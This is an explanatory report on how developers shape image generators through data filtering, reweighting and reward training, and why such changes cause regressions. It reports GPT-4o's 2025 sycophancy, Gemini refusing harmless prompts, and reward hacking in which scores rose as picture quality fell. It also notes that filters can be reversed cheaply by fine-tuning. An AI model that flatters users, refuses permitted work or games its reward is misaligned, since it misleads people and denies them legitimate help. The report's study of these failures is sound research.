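# How reliably developers can shape the behaviour of image and other generative models, and why changes cause regressions

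## How image and text generators get their behaviour, and what a regression is

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text, audio or video from what it learned in training. People make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

An image or text generator learns how to draw a hand or phrase a reply during training, without a programmer writing rules for it. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, called weights, until the outputs resemble the examples or earn high scores. Some of the behaviour also comes from the software that developers put around the finished model. To change the behaviour, a developer has to change the examples, the scores, the weights or the surrounding software, and then check what effect it had. Sometimes the change works but something else stops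 working, which engineers call a regression.

### From noise to a picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step under the guidance of a prompt, the text that describes the wanted picture. Training starts from the other end. The developer takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with noise ε. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, give the recipe for a widely used version, flow matching:

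x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. As t grows, the mixture moves in the direction ε − x₀. The network has to estimate that direction from the mixture, the value of t and the image's caption, and training reduces the squared error of the estimate. To make a new picture, the program draws fresh noise, takes the network's estimate v, moves a short way against it, and repeats. With N equal steps, each one is

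x(t − 1/N) = x(t) − (1/N) · v

Generation takes several steps because the estimate cannot be exact. A field of noise and a short prompt are compatible with many different images, and minimising squared error pushes the network towards predicting their average. The early steps therefore set a rough layout, and the later ones fill in the detail when there is less noise.

The program usually works on a compressed image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an Alibaba model in which compression shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Many systems also use classifier-free guidance, in which the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. Stronger guidance makes the picture follow the prompt more closely, but usually makes the results somewhat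 less varied.

The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves open, based on its training. For example, the prompt "A doctor in a hospital" doesn't specify age, sex or ethnicity. Different noise will produce different doctors, but the mix depends on which images and captions the developer used to train the model.

In an image generator built on a language model, one network learns text and images together. It typically builds a picture piece by piece, much as a text model builds a reply by predicting one word fragment after another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) and *Introducing 4o image generation* describe such a system, in which the GPT-4o language model generates images itself and was trained jointly on online images and text.

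### One request through a product

When a user types "a doctor in a hospital" into a chat product, the text first goes to a language model. The developer has already given this model standing instructions, called a system prompt, which can set its tone, what it should refuse and when it should call the image generator. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, the image tool OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model also checks each request against OpenAI's policies and refuses violations before image generation begins, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026).

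The next step is prompt rewriting, in which the system automatically expands or alters the request before the image model receives it. Users write a few words, while image models often train on long captions. The captions used to train Lens, a Microsoft image model, average 109 words. In *Lens* (2026), the Microsoft Lens Team call rewriting standard practice in modern systems. Their rewriter is an ordinary language model, GPT-5.5 by default, with its own system prompt, and they can replace it without retraining the image model. The Qwen Team instead train a dedicated rewriter. They use one language model to turn detailed captions into short, casual requests by dropping details such as lighting, layout and background, then train a second to turn those requests back into detailed captions.

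Prompt rewriting can determine much about the doctor in the image. One example prompt that Xu and colleagues use to compare reward models begins "An intellectual East Asian female doctor in her mid-30s" and goes on to describe her hair, her glasses and the ECG on her tablet. The prompt comes from an experiment, and nobody recorded it as a rewrite of a shorter request. But if a rewriter produces similar text, it fixes the doctor's sex, age and ethnicity before the image model starts removing noise. A developer can therefore change which doctors users see by editing the rewriter's instructions, without changing the image model.

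Some products add more steps between the request and the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and plan the image before generation starts.

The image model then runs in the serving layer, the software and settings that run a finished model for users. By default, Lens uses 20 denoising steps with guidance and takes 3.15 seconds to make a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture on one high-end graphics processor. A faster variant uses four steps without guidance and takes 0.84 seconds. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes two settings that outside developers can change in OpenAI's Images 2.6. Quality controls the level of detail, and complexity controls how much the model plans the scene. If a product changed its default for either setting from high to low, users could get a plainer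 hospital picture even though the model's weights were the same.

The output filter comes last. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a separate safety model checks the prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture, and blocks anything it classifies as breaking policy. The picture of the doctor will normally pass. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to provoke violations. For Sunburst, one of the two models in the 2.5 release, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the filters stopped 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a violating picture that a user would have seen. A good part of the product's safety on hard prompts therefore comes from filters outside the image model. Developers can also combine the filter with the prompt rewriter. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that checks the picture produced from the user's prompt and either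 keeps the prompt or revises it for another try.

Any of these parts can change while the product keeps its name. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, 2.5 in September and 2.6 in November, and all of them appeared to ChatGPT users as its image feature. Smaller changes can be made without a new version number. OpenAI reports that it has continuously improved its safety classifier and safety policies since the first GPT-4o image release. A user whose pictures of doctors look different this week cannot tell from the pictures whether the cause is a new model, a new line in a system prompt or a cheaper setting.

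### Where a developer can act, and in what order

A developer can shape a model's behaviour by choosing its training data, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples), or by training it on rewards, where a second model scores the outputs and the training favours those that score well. A developer can also edit the trained weights directly, for instance to erase a person or an artistic style. All of these methods alter the weights, and because many different pictures depend on the same weights, a change meant for pictures of doctors can also affect pictures of nurses or the lighting of the ward. Changes to instructions, filters and serving settings leave the weights alone, so a developer can undo them by restoring the old text or value.

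The Qwen Team's report shows how one developer puts these in order. Before the first training stage, eight filters remove corrupted files, images below the required resolution, duplicates, sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, badly rotated images, images with abnormally little or much information, captions that do not match their images, and captions of the wrong length. Later stages add stricter filters for sharpness and beauty. Training then proceeds in three phases, each with a lower learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

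| Phase | Training steps | Image size (pixels) | Learning rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 700,000 | 256 and 512 | 0.0001 | Basic link between words and images |
| Continued pre-training | 250,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 0.00002 | Fine detail, stronger editing |
| Fine-tuning | about 10,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 0.00001 | Better-looking pictures |

Fine-tuning takes up about one per cent of the training steps. The team say they use a low learning rate at this stage to keep the model's knowledge of the world while they improve how its output looks, so they evidently expect that careless fine-tuning could damage what the model learned earlier.

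Post-training means any training used to shape behaviour after the first large run on general data. After fine-tuning, the Qwen Team train their model on rewards. Three reward models score new pictures for beauty, match to the prompt and the quality of human figures, and two more score edited pictures. The team adjust the weight of each score during training so that none dominates. They also produce a fast version by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a longer process in fewer steps, here four instead of 40. They name the base model as the teacher for this version, although their sample pictures compare it with the reward-trained one. The Lens team distil from their reward-trained model. The choice matters because a fast version distilled from the base model has no direct source for what was learned from the rewards.

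Developers train the rewriter separately, rewarding it for the pictures that a fixed copy of the image generator makes from its prompts. The rewriter is therefore fitted to that generator, so a new generator may well need a new rewriter.

The team's software then collects failures from tests and users and sorts them by apparent cause. If the model has seen too few examples of a subject, the team adds training data. If the model has the ability but the prompt was poor, the team improves the prompt rewriter. If the output doesn't match what people want, the team uses reward training. The team then evaluates the updated model and starts the next round. Each repair therefore changes a model that already includes the earlier ones, and a wrong diagnosis leads the team to change a part that was working.

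### What a dependable method would have to do

A method for shaping behaviour is dependable if it produces the behaviour the developer intended, does so on requests that did not occur in training, leaves other behaviour unchanged, and keeps its effect after later changes to the model or product. Meeting one of these conditions is weak evidence that a method meets the others.

It is easiest to check whether the intended behaviour has appeared, provided the check uses a different measure from the one used in training. Xu and colleagues report that reward training raised their model's Elo rating, a score computed from people's choices between pairs of pictures, by 78 points to 1,193. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means the new version would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the earlier one, which would still win the other 39%.

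Improvement from reward training does not always carry over fully to kinds of request that the training left out. *Lens* compares a model trained this way on its full set of 8,406 prompts with one trained without the prompts that call for written words in the picture. On a test of rendering text, the first model averaged 0.869 and the second 0.832. Because both scores were measured after reward training, they don't show whether the second model got worse at rendering text or improved less.

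Xu and colleagues found that a technical setting called guidance could determine whether training left a model's other behaviour alone. When they used guidance both to generate the practice pictures and to update the weights, training became unstable and the images eventually collapsed. When they used it for neither, the model gradually lost some of its world knowledge and its range of styles, though nobody had set out to change its grasp of style. Using guidance only to generate the practice pictures avoided both problems.

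Developers cannot fully test on release day whether a behaviour will survive later changes, because those changes do not exist yet. The clearest example here comes from a text model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combined several changes to GPT-4o that had other purposes and had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

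### Three kinds of regression

A regression is something that worked, or was under control, before a change and fails after it. To establish one, testers have to compare the old and new versions on the same requests. A diffusion model's pictures also vary with the starting noise, so comparing one picture from each version proves little, and testers need many from each. A better average score may still hide negative flips, which are individual cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

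One kind of regression is a drop in quality. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, an image generator built on a language model, with an object detector as its reward. The detector's scores rose while measures of beauty and human preference fell. With every reward they tried, the pictures often had faults such as distorted tennis rackets and duplicated limbs.

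A model can also change its character or style while remaining competent. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger more than before, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. When Hong and colleagues trained a model with a reward that favours attractive pictures, its images had vivid, over-saturated colours. Whether such a change counts as a regression depends partly on what the developer intended and what users relied on.

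The remaining kind of regression is a lost safeguard, where a refusal, a filter or a removal stops working. An erased subject may return after unrelated fine-tuning, or a filter may let more through. Small losses are hard to establish. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the share of prompts about wrongdoing that ended in a violating picture on screen was 2.45% for the previous version, 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, the faster model. OpenAI calls such differences statistically insignificant, and by the same standard so is Sunburst's overall fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts. If that was the number, one more violating picture reached the screen with Sunburst than with the previous version, and two more with Flare, which is too few to distinguish a weaker safeguard from chance.

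## Filtering training data and correcting who appears in images

Developers can first shape an image model when they choose the pictures it is trained on. A model trained on few violent pictures will usually be bad at drawing violence, and later training on ordinary pictures is unlikely to change that. But deleting pictures changes the mix of those that remain. OpenAI and Stability AI both found that filtering out sexual content also changed how their models drew people.

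### How a filter decides what to remove

Training sets for image models hold hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, too many for people to check by hand. Developers therefore train a classifier, a smaller model that gives each picture a score, such as the estimated probability that it is sexual. They pick a threshold and delete every picture that scores above it. A lower threshold removes more unwanted pictures but also more acceptable ones.

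The acceptable pictures that a filter removes tend to resemble the unwanted ones, because the classifier scores pictures by their visual features. A filter for sexual content is more likely to delete a beach holiday photo or a medical illustration than a photograph of a bridge.

When unwanted pictures are rare, most of what a cautious filter deletes can be harmless. In an invented example, 10,000 pictures out of a million are unwanted, and a classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 4% of the rest. The filter deletes 9,900 unwanted pictures and misses 100. It also deletes 39,600 acceptable ones, so four out of five deletions are mistakes.

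When OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, the image generator it released in 2022, it filtered graphic violence and sexual content out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the internet. According to OpenAI's account, the filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of the deleted pictures did not break its content policy. OpenAI deliberately chose a threshold this strict because it reasoned that it could always teach a model something new with more data later, while making a model forget something is much harder.

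OpenAI began building its classifier for unwanted pictures with a written specification and a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. People then labelled pictures that the classifier had flagged, which helped it flag fewer harmless ones. Because this could not reveal the unwanted pictures it missed, OpenAI also trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data and noted which unwanted pictures they tended to get wrong. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar pictures and had people label them.

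### What the DALL·E 2 filter did to pictures of women

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. The filtered version generally produced less explicit and violent material when asked for it, but it also drew fewer women. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

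OpenAI counted the words in the training pictures' captions before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that "woman" may have fallen more because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, because the classifiers were biased, or both. The *DALL·E 3 System Card*, written for OpenAI's next model, mentions both causes again.

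The captions seem to have changed much less than the pictures of chief executives. If the two words had been equally common initially, these losses would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 47.8%. OpenAI gave no count of the "ceo" pictures, so the two shifts can't be compared exactly. Still, an overall figure for the dataset would have been a poor guide to what users saw when they typed that prompt.

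### Restoring the balance by reweighting

OpenAI kept the filters and gave some of the remaining pictures more weight in training, a method called reweighting. Suppose a dataset has 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, and a filter removes 20% of the pictures of women and 5% of those of men. That leaves 400 pictures of women and 475 of men, so women's share falls from 50% to 45.7%. To restore parity, the developer can multiply the training error on each picture of a woman by 475/400, or about 1.19, so that each counts as if it appeared 1.19 times in the dataset.

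A real filter affects many kinds of picture at once, and OpenAI did not want to list them by hand. Instead it trained another classifier on equal samples from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and had it estimate which dataset each picture came from. The weight of a picture is

w = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the invented example, suppose the classifier can only tell women from men. Women make up 50% of the original data and 45.7% of the filtered data, so each picture of a woman gets a weight of about 1.09 and each picture of a man about 0.92. The 400 pictures of women then count as 437.5, as do the 475 pictures of men. The ratio between the two weights is again about 1.19.

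OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this step, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule. A classifier that had learned this rule could not distinguish between the images that passed the filter, so it would give them all the same weight and correct nothing. The weak classifier detects broad categories of images that the filter made less common.

OpenAI then fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, and on the biased examples it had found earlier, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. In the weighted captions, the loss of the word "woman" shrank from 14% to 1%, and the 6% loss of "man" became a gain of 1%. (OpenAI's own sentence on this names the two words in the wrong order. The Decoder gives the right one.)

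This correction only aims to bring the model back towards the unfiltered data, which already produced more men than women for "a ceo". It also can't recover what the deleted pictures showed. If most of the 100 deleted pictures of women in the example were of swimmers, the developer has restored the number of women by giving more weight to pictures of women doing other things. OpenAI measured the result with caption words and selected prompts, but did not publish the share of women in the corrected model's pictures.

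A different filter in the same project removed far more data and did no harm that OpenAI could detect, so the kind of data removed evidently matters more than the amount. Earlier models had sometimes reproduced training pictures, so OpenAI generated pictures for 50,000 training captions and found a few hundred true copies. Nearly all were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the dataset. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. It worried that this might harm the model, since pictures of the same clock at different hours might help a model learn to draw the time. But human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained on the smaller set, and it reproduced no training pictures when OpenAI repeated the test.

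### The Stable Diffusion 2.0 filter and its reversal

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with weights that anyone could download. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company had removed adult content from the training data using a classifier made by LAION, the group that compiled the dataset. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as 0.1 and calls it "conservative". Even a picture that the classifier rated 85% likely to be safe would have been removed. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model should not be able to generate both children and pornography, so the company had to give up one of them.

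The filter removed many images of ordinary people. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people, though pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved.

Version 2.1 followed within weeks. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue entry for the model, lists 55,000 further training steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at a threshold of 0.98. At the new threshold, the filter deletes a picture only when the classifier is almost certain that it is unsafe. Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands, and said the filter still removed adult content but with fewer false positives. Version 2.1 started from a version 2.0 model trained for 1.69 million steps, so the stage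 with the looser filter was about 9% as long. That fits OpenAI's reasoning that adding something to a model is easier than removing it.

Stability AI did not publish how many images of people the first filter removed or how often either version drew people badly. It attributed the improvement in 2.1 to more data, more training and the looser filter, so the better hands may have several causes. The model card warns that faces and people may not come out properly, but Stability AI based the card on version 1's, so the warning may be older than the filter.

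Prompts that asked for a particular artist's style also worked much less well in version 2.0, and many people assumed that the company had deleted the artists' work. The Decoder reported that the company had not selectively removed artists. According to Fortune, Mostaque attributed the change to the way the model encoded its data. The release did replace the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers for the image network.

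### Gemini's range of people

OpenAI's reweighting was meant to undo the effect of a filter. In February 2024 Google tried, more ambitiously, to decide what range of people its Gemini chatbot should show. The chatbot's new image feature ran on Google's Imagen 2 model. In the company's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature so that a user anywhere in the world who asked for football players, or for someone walking a dog, might get a range of people.

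The tuning failed to account for prompts that should clearly not produce a range of people. Users received pictures of Black men as Nazis, as *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) recounts. Raghavan also said that over time the model became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive. About three weeks after launch, Google paused the model's ability to generate images of people and promised to test it extensively before turning it back on.

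Raghavan's examples show why this is hard to get right. "Someone walking a dog" leaves the person's ethnicity open, while "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it. A request for a soldier in a particular army in 1940 doesn't mention ethnicity, but history largely determines it, and recognising that case requires some historical knowledge. A system that applies the same correction to every prompt without an ethnic term will depict the soldier wrongly, even though the correction suits the dog walker.

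Google did not disclose the mechanism, and "tuned" could refer to the training data, fine-tuning, the system prompt or prompt rewriting. The company published no rates of wrong pictures or refusals, and it did not explain why the caution grew after launch. These gaps limit what we can learn from the incident about any one method.

### Who appears in current image models

Newer models still have strong defaults, although developers have had several more years to work on the problem. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations. They used five neutral phrasings, such as "a headshot of a" followed by the job, and generated 100 pictures of each occupation with each model, or 8,000 in all. A program called DeepFace classified the person in each picture.

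| Model | Men in pictures | Women's shortfall against the US workforce | White people in pictures | Sensitivity to phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points | 56.7% | 9.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points | 57.1% | 12.0 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 points | 60.7% | 12.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points | 62.0% | 13.3 |

The last column gives the typical spread in the share of men across the five phrasings, in percentage points. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes closest to the workforce on gender, but it has the highest share of white people and its results depend most on the user's wording. Despite its better gender average, it clearly regressed on at least one occupation, making 98% of pilots men, compared with 80–88% in the earlier models.

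Versions 1.5 and 2.1 are statistically indistinguishable in their share of men, so the adult-content filter had no detectable effect on this measure. This is weak evidence that the filter was harmless, because Stability AI had loosened it before version 2.1, the text encoder had also changed, and such a filter may not remove pictures of people at work.

The labels also have limits. One of the researchers checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with DeepFace on apparent gender in 48. The check was small and didn't cover the racial labels. Errors at that rate can't account for a majority of 70% or more, but they could matter for occupations near an even split.

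Developers also have to decide whether the right share is the one found in the workforce or an equal split. In the US figures that Gupta and Brown use, 87% of nurses are women, so a model that matched the workforce would be 37 percentage points away from parity. The choice hardly matters for some occupations. Women are 82% of social workers in the same figures but were 22% of those drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is too few by either standard.

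Two commercial models showed even stronger defaults in early 2026. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone". He made 400 pictures with each prompt on each model, 3,200 in total. DeepFace classified 93.7% of Gemini's people as women and 70.6% of GPT's as men. Pooling the two sets gives 61.5% women, a smaller imbalance than either model's, because the models skew in opposite directions.

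Small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed the share of men and women in GPT Image 1.5's output. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women. Gemini produced more than 86% women for all four prompts. Almost everyone in both models' images was classified as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT), and none of Gemini's 1,600 people were classified as Black.

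Google said in 2024 that it wanted users who didn't specify what kind of person to draw to see what might be a range of people. In this audit, a later Google model drew a woman 99% of the time when asked for "a person". Balestrio used Google's and Microsoft's developer interfaces with default settings. Pictures in the consumer apps may differ, because a language model may rewrite the prompt there. He also noticed that the models often gave women make-up and warm lighting, which affects measured skin tone, so the racial categories and the skin measurements don't always agree.

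Other recent studies also find that the direction of the skew depends on the model. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* reports that two Stable Diffusion models drew only men as chief executives and Meta's Emu drew 98% men, while OpenAI's model drew 82% women in one comparison. Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five occupations and reported 68.5% men in 100 pictures, against 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. The 68.5% figure deserves little weight, because they call the comparison exploratory and 100 pictures cannot yield exactly that percentage.

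A test that only looks for differences between occupations can miss a racial skew common to all of them. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found little racial difference between Flux-1's pictures of high-income and low-income workers because the model drew mostly white people in both groups.

Users can try to correct the balance by asking for diversity in their prompts, with mixed success. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), a pilot study of five occupations, found that such prompts made the people drawn by Google's Imagen 4 and by SDXL Turbo much more varied. DALL·E 3 changed little. Grok-2 Image often overcorrected and produced groups that were uniform in a different way, a problem similar to Gemini's. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore fail when the user switches to another.

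### How long a filter's effect lasts

The best argument for filtering is that its effects last. Safeguards added after training leave much of the ability in the weights, where later training can bring it out again. A model that never learned something has less to recover. Most of the measurements come from text models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments). The filtered models resisted this better than the alternatives in all cases but one.

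Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, the more relevant test for ordinary updates, weakened the safeguards that the researchers had added after training but did not change the filtered models' performance on the biological questions. A developer who fine-tunes a filtered model for an unrelated purpose therefore has less reason to worry that the removed ability will return by accident.

A determined person can still reverse a filter cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the text-model safeguard would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. Their own experiments compared protein-sequence models trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins, more so in larger models, and barely changed it on other proteins.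 When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins, almost all of the lost performance came back. For the largest model, this took $47 to $79 of computing and no more than about 0.4% as much data as the original training.

The side effects in that study were much smaller than those in image models. One likely reason is that the researchers could identify viral proteins by database labels and sequence similarity, so they removed a fairly distinct group. Sexual pictures and ordinary pictures of people overlap far more, and an image filter can only estimate from appearance which ones are sexual.

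Direct evidence on image models is less favourable. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) found that current methods of filtering children out of the training data gave limited protection in closed models and none in open-weight ones. The filtering also impaired harmless pictures of playgrounds and changed how the models drew women and mothers. The paper notes that other researchers had obtained explicit pictures from Stable Diffusion 2 models, despite the filter that had removed so many ordinary people.

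How much this counts against filtering depends on who can retrain the model. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the filter is only a modest obstacle to people who want to undo it. Outsiders can normally only prompt a closed model, so the filter is likely to last until the developer changes it. The main objection to filtering a closed model's data is the damage to everything that resembles the removed material, because the developer may discover it only after paying for the full training run. The developer can add data back if the filter removed too much, as Stability AI did, but if it removed too little, the developer has to train again from the start or try to remove the unwanted subject from the finished weights.

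## Training an image model on rewards and human preferences

Choosing the training data gives developers little direct control over whether a picture has the right number of fingers or follows a long prompt. They therefore also use reward training, in which a program scores pictures the model generates and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring pictures more likely.

This works very well on whatever the program measures. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval from 63% to 95%. GenEval tests whether pictures show the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. But no program measures everything people care about in a picture, and training can raise the score while making the unmeasured qualities worse.

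### From human choices to a reward model

Most people can usually say which of two pictures they prefer, but would struggle to score pictures consistently out of 100. Developers therefore show people two pictures made from the same prompt and record which one they choose. Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard of AI models, collects these votes from users who aren't told which models made the pictures. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of about 5 million such votes on pictures from more than 100 models, after careless voters and poor prompts were removed.

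They used the votes to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and a picture and outputs one number, r. The usual way to connect these numbers to votes is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two pictures have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning. If one picture's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded votes. If 60% of voters choose a vivid picture over a muted one, the vivid picture's reward should end up about 0.41 higher. This difference is the same whether voters chose the picture for its colours, its accuracy or the face of the person in it.

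A reward can also be calculated with a fixed rule. To train a model to write words in pictures, Liu and colleagues counted the character changes needed to correct the text, divided by its length, and subtracted the result from 1. If the prompt is for a sign reading "OPEN" and the picture shows "OPFN", the reward is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. This rule measures spelling exactly but doesn't measure whether the sign looks real.

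*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of reward as lossy compression. People judge a picture by many qualities, and the reward reduces these qualities to one number, so a good picture and a badly flawed one can receive the same score. Strong training also pushes the generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable for such outputs.

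### The objective and the KL penalty

To stop the generator from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, developers usually add a KL penalty, which charges it for moving away from its starting version. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, c)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x, c)] is the average reward over the training prompts c and the pictures x that the model makes from them. π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of it from the start of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ in the pictures they tend to make. It is zero when they behave identically and large when the trained model often makes pictures that the frozen copy would almost never make. The developer chooses β, which sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

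The penalty is easy to compute for a flow-matching model. Liu and colleagues give the trained network and the frozen copy the same partly denoised picture, and each estimates v, the direction in which to move the picture. The penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two estimates.

A known result, which He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use to analyse reward hacking, gives the model that would do best on this objective:

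p(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

The ideal model's probability of making a given picture is therefore the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. Suppose the starting model makes vivid and muted pictures equally often, and 60% of voters prefer the vivid ones, which gives them the lead of 0.41 from the earlier example. With β = 1, the ideal model makes vivid pictures 60% of the time, matching the vote. With β = 0.1, it makes them 98% of the time. A weak penalty can therefore turn a modest majority preference into almost uniform output, even if the reward model has learned the votes perfectly.

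A strong penalty makes it hard to teach the model to do something it rarely does. If the starting model almost never draws ten objects when asked for ten, correct pictures have a tiny π₀(x), and they stay rare unless their reward is very high.

### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs without a reward model

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks of using a separate reward model. The developer has to generate new pictures for each update and run several large models at once. Training is often unstable, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate model by training the generator directly on the human choices.

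The method rearranges the formula for the ideal model. If rewards determine how often the ideal model makes each picture, then those frequencies also reveal the rewards:

r(x) = β · log(p(x) / π₀(x)) + constant

The constant is the same for any two pictures made from the same prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The developer can then adjust the generator until its probabilities, relative to the frozen copy's, predict the votes.

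It is impractical to calculate exactly how likely a diffusion model is to produce a given picture. Diffusion-DPO uses denoising error instead, on the principle that a model removes noise more accurately from pictures it is likely to produce. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) sets out the derivation, which replaces the exact loss with an upper bound and then approximates it. As *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the program adds noise to the preferred and the rejected picture, and both the trained network and the frozen copy try to estimate that noise. It then calculates

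Δ = (trained error − frozen error, on the preferred picture) − (trained error − frozen error, on the rejected picture)

loss = −log σ(−kΔ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here k is a positive number that includes β. A more negative Δ gives a lower loss. Suppose the frozen copy's error is 0.30 on both pictures. If training lowers the error to 0.28 on the preferred picture and raises it to 0.31 on the rejected one, Δ is −0.02 − 0.01, or −0.03.

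A falling loss doesn't prove that the model has improved at drawing what people chose, because the loss depends only on the difference between the changes in error on the two pictures. If the errors instead rose to 0.31 and 0.35, Δ would be 0.01 − 0.05, or −0.04. The loss would be lower still, although the network had become worse at both pictures.

Diffusion-DPO also inherits any bias in the votes. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pictures, so it gets no feedback on new faults that appear during training. Liu and colleagues report that their method, which scores newly generated pictures throughout training, outperformed a flow-matching version of DPO by a large margin.

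### Flow-GRPO: comparing pictures within a group

Flow-GRPO adapts a method developers had used to improve reasoning in language models. It makes several pictures from one prompt and compares their scores. Ordinary flow-matching generation is random only in its initial noise, but this kind of training needs further randomness to try variations and reinforce the ones that score well. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little fresh noise at each denoising step and correct for it so that the model should still produce the same overall mix of pictures. During training they use 10 steps per picture instead of the usual 40, which makes the pictures rougher but still good enough to score.

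The program turns each score into an advantage, which says how far the picture stands above or below its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.141, so their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The algorithm then makes the denoising steps that led to the 0.6 picture more likely and those that led to the 0.2 picture less likely, with a limit on how much it can gain from any one change. The two pictures that scored 0.4 contribute nothing to this part of the update.

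The algorithm uses only the scores. If the 0.6 picture is oversaturated and has a distorted hand, the update makes pictures with those flaws more likely, even if a person would have chosen one of the 0.4 pictures.

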